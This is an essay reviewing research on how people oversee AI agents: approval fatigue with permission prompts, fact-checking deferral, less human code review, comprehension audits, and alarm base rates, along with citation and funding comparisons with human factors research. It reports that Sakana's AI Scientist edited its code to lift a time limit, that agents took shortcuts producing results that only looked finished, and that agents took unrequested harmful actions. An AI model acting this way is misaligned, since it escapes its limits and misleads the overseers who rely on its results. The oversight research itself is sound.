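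Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models. According to a summary on the wiki jc-aiwiki, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so long stretches were still unusual.

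Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that users now delegate discretion as well as action, because they give an agent a goal and let it decide how to reach it. Their example is The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs experiments and writes up the results. When experiments exceeded the developers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results would not know that it had broken a rule.

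RLHF takes no account of this kind of history. It looks for a model that maximises the average of r̂(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r̂ is the reward model's estimate of a rater's judgement. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose maximising a sum over a whole collaboration instead:

E[Σ r(xₜ, hₜ, mₜ; everything before step t)]

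Here xₜ is the situation at step t, and hₜ and mₜ are what the human and the model do. An answer the user likes can lower the total reward if it leads them to stop checking, and a tiresome question can raise it. McRuer treated pilot and aircraft as one system in 1965 for much the same reason. But estimating this reward would take records of people's work over weeks or months, which are harder to collect than ratings of single answers.

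Chen and colleagues come from machine learning and the social and decision sciences. They drew on a 2025 workshop with 70 participants, split roughly evenly between the two sides. Participants most often named a lack of theory about human–AI interaction as the barrier to progress. Chen and colleagues look for that theory in HCI, cognitive science and organisational psychology. They don't name human factors, although they cite research on how aviation and military crews coordinate.

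### Sending people the doubtful cases

If attention is scarce, it makes sense to direct it to where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and their co-authors tested this idea on fact-checking. They are alignment researchers at Google DeepMind, but the first keyword on their paper is "HCI".

Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence, and sent the sentence to people if the share was 62% or less.

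Across all 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But a majority vote of raters beat the AI on the 280 doubtful sentences, so sending only those to people, about 15% of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This method can't catch mistakes that the AI makes confidently. Going by the percentages, the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 125 of these were among the 1,638 that people would never see. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%.

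Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten experiments, one without help and nine in which raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. An average of 72 people took part in each. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on these sentences in six of the experiments.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
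|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the selected evidence clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The quotations were genuine even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, which may be why they did no harm. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters a great deal when correct and misled them when wrong, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the information might be misleading. Skitka's students had made the same kind of error with a much simpler aid. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters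 ignored the opposing cases, as some of Parrish's judges had done.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence experiment with more people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, and raters get better with practice. In a final round, individuals without help averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and people who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those without help.

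When these practised raters judged the doubtful sentences without help, overall accuracy was 90.3%, so some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The comparison among the ten experiments is better evidence that showing people quotations helps, because those groups worked at the same time. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target", and a company that tests an aid on new raters would have to test it again once those raters have experience.

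### Approving, interrupting and ignoring agents

Jain's raters only had to check facts, but people who use coding agents are trying to finish a project, and many avoid checking each step. Anthropic reported in an earlier article that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, though the two figures may cover different groups of users. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

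Experienced users still supervise the agent. In the study of millions of interactions, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 or more did so in over 40%. But interruptions rose with experience too, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Digital Watch reports that these users step in when something seems unusual. In Sheridan and Hennessy's terms, they have moved from instructing the machine step by step to monitoring it and intervening. Interruptions may have risen partly because an agent that doesn't pause for approval gives its user more to interrupt. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many problems users missed.

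In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people added little to the automatic check. The check blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands also looked harmless to people. Jain's raters, by contrast, were useful because they stayed fairly accurate where the AI was weak.

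Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends reviewing actions by hand when the stakes are high. If people follow that advice, the riskier work goes through manual approval, which would explain some of the difference.

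In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) gives the company's practical argument that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Human factors researchers have long studied fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise. Under the new default, the agent usually looks for a safer route when the check blocks an action, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People therefore see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them concern doubtful actions, much as in Jain's experiment. Anthropic gives no figures on whether people read these rarer prompts more carefully.

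### Twice the code, less human review

A developer who lets an agent run unsupervised can still check the finished code. In most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The team, mostly software engineering researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

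| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. He and colleagues cite a warning from automation research that people rely on a system too much when they can't keep up with it.

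Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change written by AI, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, we would expect more reversals once they reviewed less. This is evidence that less human attention need not quickly make software worse.

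The share of changes that were reversed did not rise, perhaps because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people had never caught much. Reversals are also a crude measure, because a team can repair a fault without undoing the whole change. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. The number of reversals per developer also rose, by a factor of 1.4. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out hidden defects, outages or code that is harder to maintain.

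Some code reviewers now let AI direct their attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found that 25% of respondents used AI to decide which changes to examine more closely, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. Relying on AI in this way has the same weakness as Jain's method, since the reviewer may never see a fault that the AI rates as unimportant. However, when an AI had commented on a pull request that developers were reviewing, 89% of them checked whether the comment was valid.

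### Human supervision as a research problem

Geoffrey Irving, who with Amanda Askell had appealed for social scientists in 2019, returned to the subject at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, argues that every stage of alignment training depends on human judgements that researchers have hardly examined. It calls for research on five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, their attention is limited, they struggle to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their own expertise.

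In earlier experiments, Parrish's judges were biased towards longer arguments, Anthropic's testers seemed to run short of attention, and Wen's student programmers often approved code that did not work. To judge whether an agent's unusual step prevented a problem or caused one, an overseer also needs to work out what would have happened without it.

Human factors researchers could help most with the limits of human attention and with checking a machine that knows more than its operator. They could help much less with contested values, because their experiments usually took a system's goals as given.

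Voudouris and his co-authors, who include cognitive scientists as well as alignment researchers, call for tools from the cognitive and social sciences. Three of them also helped write a proposal for a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, which calls the limited role of cognitive science in AI development surprising. The proposal's 14 references include Irving and Askell's paper and work on judgement and bias by Daniel Kahneman and Gerd Gigerenzer, but nothing from human factors. The proposal is only two pages long, so this is weak evidence about what its authors have read.

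UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* asks whether training should give more weight to raters who are confident or well calibrated, whether raters should discuss their judgements first, and whether extra time per answer is worth having fewer answers. It also asks whether people rely on an AI assistant more or less than its accuracy justifies, by following it "slavishly" or ignoring it. These questions are close to those that Lee and See asked about trust.

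In one item of its agenda, UK AISI considers a person who checks "a stream of data which is nearly all fine" for rare failures. It notes that sustained attention is difficult in this situation and asks for ways to help. Mackworth had studied the same difficulty and found a temporary remedy. The agenda cites psychologists on group decisions and on how long people should deliberate, but no vigilance research for this item.

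### What an overseer needs besides attention

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework by Susanne Gaube and colleagues that came out of the Dagstuhl seminar, sets out what human oversight requires. It draws on human factors as well as HCI, psychology and law, and cites Bainbridge and Sheridan directly. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so someone must be assigned to do it, trained for it and given enough time. The overseer must monitor the system and be able to intervene. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

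Their framework separates the task from its oversight. In one of their examples, an AI marks possible bleeding on a brain scan, and a radiologist uses the marks to make a diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance, and a compliance officer might separately enforce the law. Oversight works at different speeds, from correcting one patient's report to retraining the system after a pattern of errors. A developer who approves their own agent's commands does both the task and the oversight, so nobody else is there to notice when they stop reading the commands.

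Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. The first, handover, requires a person to take control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires them to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires them to correct the AI's mistakes while leaving its good work alone, up to the point of complementarity. Jain's experiments reached synergy on fact-checking, while most of Anthropic's testers failed at error detection. This suggests a law requiring "human oversight" could mean very different things in practice.

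Passi and Singh belong to Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, and they use fieldwork, a social science method. They observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a graph. The team runs each agent under set conditions, then examines its outputs and logs. Some results looked finished, but closer review showed that the agent had taken a shortcut, lined up the data wrongly or relied on a flawed reference.

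Approving commands one by one might not have revealed these faults, because each step can look reasonable even when the overall method is wrong. Passi and Singh argue that users can intervene in time only if they know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. They describe three ways to oversee an agent: setting its limits beforehand, watching it work and auditing it afterwards. A laboratory set up to test agents has more time for auditing than most. They warn that in other settings, a user who lacks time or authority may be there only to take the blame.

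Passi and Singh also write that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. This resembles Bainbridge's last irony, although people in the 1992 complacency experiment were no better at noticing the faults the system missed when it missed more of them. Passi and Singh want designers to add deliberate pauses where a user can inspect or redirect the agent. The permission prompts show that if such pauses come too often, users start responding to them out of habit.

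Overseers also need motivation. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and gave feedback on the AI's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. Most of the researchers work in HCI and AI, and one is a psychologist.

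The researchers then changed the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature helped them feel part of a team. But the tutors still doubted whether they were making a difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first, and the course used it to update the AI only once. A study of eight tutors at one university can't show how common such doubt is. But it would be a different problem from a vigilance decrement, and rest breaks would not solve it.

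### Examining the people responsible

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) draw on law and governance to address AI companies that use AI to build the next generation of models. Because someone can read every line of code and still not understand what it does, they propose testing whether the people responsible for the work understand it. They quote an Anthropic employee who realised on some days that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

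Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that no expert can understand. They know of no research on how people could keep up, and no leading AI company that has documented using scalable oversight methods in production.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors follow a company's research and choose one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. The people responsible must then explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Together they must thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. They need only be familiar with the main findings, and they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If they fail, they must stop work on that contribution, and on any release that depends on it,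 until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence that attention is falling. They analysed leading open-source AI projects and found more code but fewer human review comments per line. That doesn't prove that people understand less, because AI may write longer code that needs less comment. He and colleagues found that, at the company in the pull request study, changes written by AI drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers there had too much work of every kind, and did not neglect AI's work in particular.

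Bodkin and colleagues cite Bainbridge's argument that automation makes a system harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills. They also cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect on AI researchers. The effect may be weaker if auditors examine only a small sample of the work, because a team could reasonably expect most of its contributions to go unexamined.

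## How separate the fields are: citations, co-authors and funders

Bodkin and colleagues cited Bainbridge on why automated systems are hard to oversee, while UK AISI's research agenda includes the question of how to help people catch rare failures but cites no research on vigilance. Examples like these can't show how separate the fields are, because it is easy to find more of either kind. A better measure would be the share of references in a large set of alignment papers that are to human factors research, along with the share of references in human factors papers that are to alignment research. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

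The closest evidence is *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), which maps the works that researchers cite when they study people's trust in AI. It links two journals whenever the same article cites both, and journals with many links in common form a cluster. One of the three main clusters is human factors and ergonomics, and its best-connected journal is *Human Factors*. Influential articles in that journal include Lee and See's on trust and Parasuraman and Riley's on misuse and disuse. Researchers who study trust in AI therefore know this literature well, but because they chose to study trust, their reading is little evidence of what people who train language models have read.

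Studies of AI safety as a field have measured things other than its separation from human factors. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found that research activity had grown significantly since 2015 and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic.

### A count of 839 references

The table gives a rough count, done by hand, for a sample of four works about people overseeing AI. Two of them, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Anthropic's 2022 experiment in which people questioned an unreliable assistant, are already familiar. The third is *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey by Ji and colleagues. The fourth is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that AI agents doing alignment research could make errors that human reviewers fail to catch.

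A reference counts as human factors research if it appeared in a human factors journal or one of its authors is a leading human factors researcher. HCI work does not count.

| Work | References counted | From human factors |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 170 | 0 |
| Anthropic's experiment with an unreliable assistant (2022) | 31 | 0 |
| *AI Alignment* (2023) | 603 | 1 |
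| Bowkis and colleagues (2026) | 35 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 839 | 1 or 2 |

The survey count covers the first 603 entries of an alphabetical list, from Abbass to Rokeach. Bainbridge, Lee and See, and Parasuraman would all fall in that range, but none appears. Sheridan and Skitka would come later, so the count does not cover them.

The one clear case is a review of the risks of artificial general intelligence by Scott McLean, Paul Salmon and other human factors researchers, and even that review is about alignment's own subject. The doubtful case is an article by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when to trust expert intuition. Klein is known for studying how firefighters and other experienced people make decisions, and many human factors researchers would consider him one of their own. Bowkis and colleagues cite the article for a point about sciences in which hypotheses are hard to check.

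The rule misses some contact between the fields. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a 2012 review of automation bias when they warn that reviewers under pressure to check a lot of AI work quickly will catch fewer mistakes. Automation bias is a human factors topic, but the review appeared in a medical informatics journal. The survey lists an article by Hussein Abbass on dividing work between people and automation and on trust between them, but its closing discussion of future research cites Abbass only for the observation that society is becoming more closely integrated with AI.

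These researchers do read outside machine learning. Amodei and colleagues cited six works of econometrics, the oldest from 1949, because economists had long worked on models that are only partly specified. They also cited a recording of a *Super Mario World* game in which the player exploits a bug to run arbitrary code. The survey lists five works on social value orientation (how people weigh their own gains against someone else's), the oldest from 1968. In the entries counted, it cites decades-old psychology on what people value, but none on how well people keep watch.

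The omission from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have mattered more than the others, because many later researchers took their problems from that paper's list. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Amodei and colleagues arrived at the list by surveying the 170 works.

HCI is better represented in the same kind of count. Three of the 31 references in the paper on Anthropic's 2022 experiment come from HCI conferences or journals, and all three are about people making decisions with help from an AI. This fits the earlier examples in which findings about reliance reached alignment researchers through HCI.

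Four lists are a small, hand-picked sample, and a different choice would change the total. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking paper cites Lee and See, and the framework from the Dagstuhl seminar cites both Bainbridge and Sheridan. But the two Berkeley papers of 2016 and the 2026 workshop proposal on cognitive science have 53 references between them, none about supervisory control. It is also unclear how many such references to expect. Machine learning researchers mostly cite machine learning, and one or two references in 839 might be normal for an outside field. The count covers only citations in alignment work, so it can't show how often human factors researchers cite alignment work.

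### Co-authors across a different divide

Co-authors have closer contact than people who cite each other. No study seems to have measured co-authorship between human factors and alignment either, but one has measured it between AI safety and AI ethics. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, and ask who is responsible for them.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers published by 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard off-topic matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They built a network from the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

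In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, about 50% of collaborations would be within a group. Of safety researchers' collaborations, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the overall total but also once in each group's total. For example, if there were 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them, the within-group share would be 100 out of 136 for safety, 77 out of 113 for ethics, and 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, for the whole network.

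These invented numbers reproduce the published percentages almost exactly, but they assume that everyone belongs to one group or the other. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors with at least two papers as mixed, and may have either left them out of this calculation or assigned each to a side. If they left them out, they removed the people most likely to connect the two groups, and 83.1% overstates the real separation.

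Roytburg and Miller's best-known result, according to the abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. But the results table covers authors, not papers, and shows that 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. This means a few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever they work on, and the divide between safety and ethics adds very little to the figure.

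Another of their tests, which is more convincing, counts the co-author links between safety and ethics authors. Five or fewer links connect 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. The two groups are further apart than expected by chance, though not by a very large margin.

None of this measures the distance between alignment and human factors, because none of the 12 conferences belongs to human factors or HCI, and Roytburg and Miller left out journals and preprints. A human factors specialist who wrote with an alignment researcher in the journal *Human Factors* would not appear in the network. Roytburg and Miller also point out that co-authorship measures social separation, and that ideas can pass between people who never write together.

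Safety and ethics researchers attend the same conferences but collaborate little, so groups with no conference in common seem likely to collaborate even less. The comparison is imperfect because safety and ethics researchers have argued for years. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. Alignment and human factors researchers have had little contact but no such quarrel, so they might find it easier to work together.

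Roytburg and Miller list human supervision as common ground, since ethics researchers who study accountability and safety researchers who study scalable oversight both want people to supervise complex systems reliably. Human factors researchers have been working on that for longer than either group.

### Where each field publishes

Human factors researchers publish mostly in journals such as *Human Factors* and *Ergonomics*, and in the proceedings of their societies' meetings. Alignment has no equivalent. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they added papers from the websites of 35 organisations, and from individual researchers, to a collection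 from an earlier review. They left out blog posts, although they note that safety researchers often discuss their latest work in them.

The 35 organisations include Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and UK AISI, but no human factors laboratory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, which is a sensible way to keep a collection manageable. But most human factors studies are about a particular application, such as a cockpit or a control room, so the rule would probably exclude them even if their authors called the work AI safety. If researchers use a collection like this one to measure the distance between the fields, part of the gap they find will come from the selection rule.

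Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts, not references. They found that safety and ethics researchers share several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They also warn that if the two groups work side by side without engaging, one may rediscover the other's ideas and never cite them. This description would also fit some of the rater experiments.

Even researchers who try to connect alignment with the study of people tend to look to HCI for research on people. *Position* (2024), a review that calls for "bidirectional" alignment between people and AI, draws on 34,190 papers from 2019 to January 2024. Its search covered four HCI venues, including CHI, and the main conferences on machine learning and language processing, with papers added from two AI ethics conferences, but it included no human factors journal. A reader could learn a lot from the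 review about how people use AI without learning that human factors also studies this.

### Who paid for the research

The sponsors of human factors research usually owned the machines and employed their operators. The armed services and NASA, for example, requested or paid for much of the work on radar watching, undersea robots, complacency and automation bias.

Alignment researchers had no such sponsor at first and depended on private donors, above all Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The foundation gives away money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI.

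Publicly recorded grants for AI safety came to about $764 million by mid-2026:

| Source | Recorded grants | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Private donors and foundations | $415 million | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Governments | $339 million | UK AISI, the British research agency ARIA |
| AI companies' joint fund | $9 million | AI Safety Fund |

These totals are rough. Some government figures are budgets that ministers announced, not money that researchers have received. Records are much more complete for recent years than for early ones, which exaggerates the growth. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals add up to about $305 million, but only $177 million of that appears as individual grants. Most importantly, the table leaves out what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spend on their own safety teams, which do a good deal of alignment research.

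The two fields had almost no sponsors in common until around 2023, when governments became large funders of alignment research. A program manager at the Office of Naval Research might have known the work of both Sheridan and a younger engineer with a similar problem, and could have introduced them, but nobody at a private AI safety foundation had a reason to follow research on radar operators.

The two fields now share some funders. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the human factors committee in the 1980s, offered $20 million for research on safe machine learning systems, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent $10 million on defences against inputs designed to fool a model. But sharing a funder doesn't guarantee contact between the fields, and DARPA's programme dealt with the machine and not its operator. UK AISI is a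 better example of what a government funder can do, because alignment researchers and cognitive scientists on its staff write papers together.

Researchers also enter the two fields differently. Many human factors researchers learned to run experiments on people while training in psychology or engineering, while many alignment researchers enter through fellowships and courses run by the safety community. These programmes count as field-building, which received about $326 million of the recorded grants, more than any area of research. That figure is inflated because it includes large government programmes such as the taskforce that became UK AISI. It would be fairly easy to check how many of the courses assign anything by Bainbridge or Sheridan, and this might be a better guide to the next generation of researchers than any count of references.

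### Two ideas that did cross over

Some work on advanced AI does borrow from this older research. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a team at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to classify progress towards artificial general intelligence in *Levels of AGI*. Besides rating how capable an AI system is, they rate how much autonomy people give it. Their scale has six levels:

- no AI
- AI as a tool
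- AI as a consultant, which helps when someone asks
- AI as a collaborator
- AI as an expert, which leads the work while a person guides it
- AI as an agent that works by itself

The framework by Morris and colleagues is a scale of levels of automation in the tradition of Sheridan and Verplank. They hoped it would become a common language, much as the levels of driving automation have for cars. They also attach risks to each level, including some familiar from human factors, such as people losing skills when they use AI as a tool and trusting it too much when they use it as a consultant. In their view, a more capable system makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still have good reasons to choose a lower one.

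The scale has the same weakness as many earlier adaptations. It gives one level to a whole working relationship, which usually contains many decisions. A coding agent may act as an expert when it writes a function and as a consultant when it suggests deleting a database. The scale also came by a familiar route, through Morris, who is best known as an HCI researcher.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, borrowed from safety engineering. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he and his co-authors argued that AI researchers should learn from industries that already manage dangerous technology. They use a formula from disaster planning:

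risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment research reduces the hazard, because a model with better goals is less dangerous. Monitoring reduces exposure by catching problems early, and robustness reduces vulnerability by making systems harder to break.

They also use the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. Each layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Several imperfect safeguards can therefore work well together if they fail in different cases.

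Anthropic's planted commands show why that condition matters. If the automatic check and the testers had failed independently, only 9.5% of the dangerous commands would have got past both. In fact 10.4% did, because the testers were more likely to miss commands that the check had also missed.

Reason's model is mainly about how organisations prevent accidents, and it doesn't cover how long a person can stay alert or when they will trust a machine too much. Hendrycks therefore brought in related research, but not the experiments on supervision. But *AI Alignment* lists both of these papers, so its readers can meet some of Reason's ideas second-hand, which a count by author or journal would miss.

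It is harder to tell whether alignment researchers have adopted safety engineers' habits along with their vocabulary. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out criteria for good research practice, drawn partly from safety engineering, and checks a random sample of alignment papers against them. None of the sampled papers on RLHF or mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) tested the worst case, though some in a few other areas did. But the study's protocol requires only 30 papers across four areas, so each of those two results may rest on seven or eight papers.

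## Human factors findings that alignment work has left out

Reference counts show that alignment researchers rarely cite human factors research. Of the findings they have missed as a result, five seem most useful for overseeing AI agents. These concern alarms for rare events, taking over from a machine, the degree of automation, skill loss, and the number of machines one person can supervise.

Research on AI agents from 2025 and 2026 mentions all five findings in some form, and one or two have influenced designs, so "left out" is too strong for most of them. But researchers have mostly listed the findings as risks or modeled them mathematically, and have seldom tested what people do.

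### When almost every alarm is false

If one in every 1,000 actions an agent takes is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in 54 is real. Out of 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It is good at telling the two apart, with a d′ of about 3.3, but harmful actions are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

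| Monitor | Alarms per 100,000 actions | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 5,090 | 95 | 1 in 54 |
| 1% false alarms | 1,094 | 95 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.1% false alarms | 195 | 95 | 1 in 2 |
| 5% false alarms, then a second monitor of the same quality | 340 | 90 | 1 in 4 |

The last row assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both are similar language models.

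People who hear mostly false alarms tend to stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

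Answering alarms only as often as they turn out to be real is hard to justify. If all the alarms look alike, someone who answers a quarter of them will miss three quarters of the real ones. It would be better to work out whether the alarms are worth checking, and then check all or none. With one real alarm in 54, checking them all is worthwhile if missing a real one is more than 54 times as bad as having to make a check. If a check takes a minute, it is therefore worth checking for any mistake that would take an hour to repair. A developer who ignores the alarms because nearly all of them are false may be making a mistake.

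Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people, who dealt with alarms while doing other work. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When half or fewer were true and people had no way to check them, most people left a significant number unanswered. Letting people check alarms against other information greatly reduced this effect, even when checking took more effort, but a heavier workload did affect the result. Both findings are relevant to developers, who can usually check an alarm by reading the command but often have other work to do. Even the lowest share of true alarms tested, one in ten, is more than five times as high as one in 54.

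Some evidence comes from workplaces where true alarms are much rarer. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, cites one large organisation that linked only about 0.01% of its daily alerts to true attacks. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day about public health data, gave up on the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand. They couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts was calm or the system was badly calibrated.

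AI researchers have taken base rates into account when designing oversight. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests ways of catching agents that leak information, states that an overseer needs to know how many alarms are real. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. Stopping the agent at every flag would interrupt most episodes, so the paper recommends a stricter threshold for stopping agents. However, the number of flags can't show how carefully a person will read them.

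*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a human reviewer who tires while checking 125 agent actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. More human review made the system less safe, but only because Turan assumed that reviewers tire this way, as he acknowledges. Two thirds of the actions also counted as dangerous, so the simulated reviewer was not looking for rare events. An experiment with real reviewers and one dangerous action in 1,000 would be more informative, though it would need a lot of reviewing.

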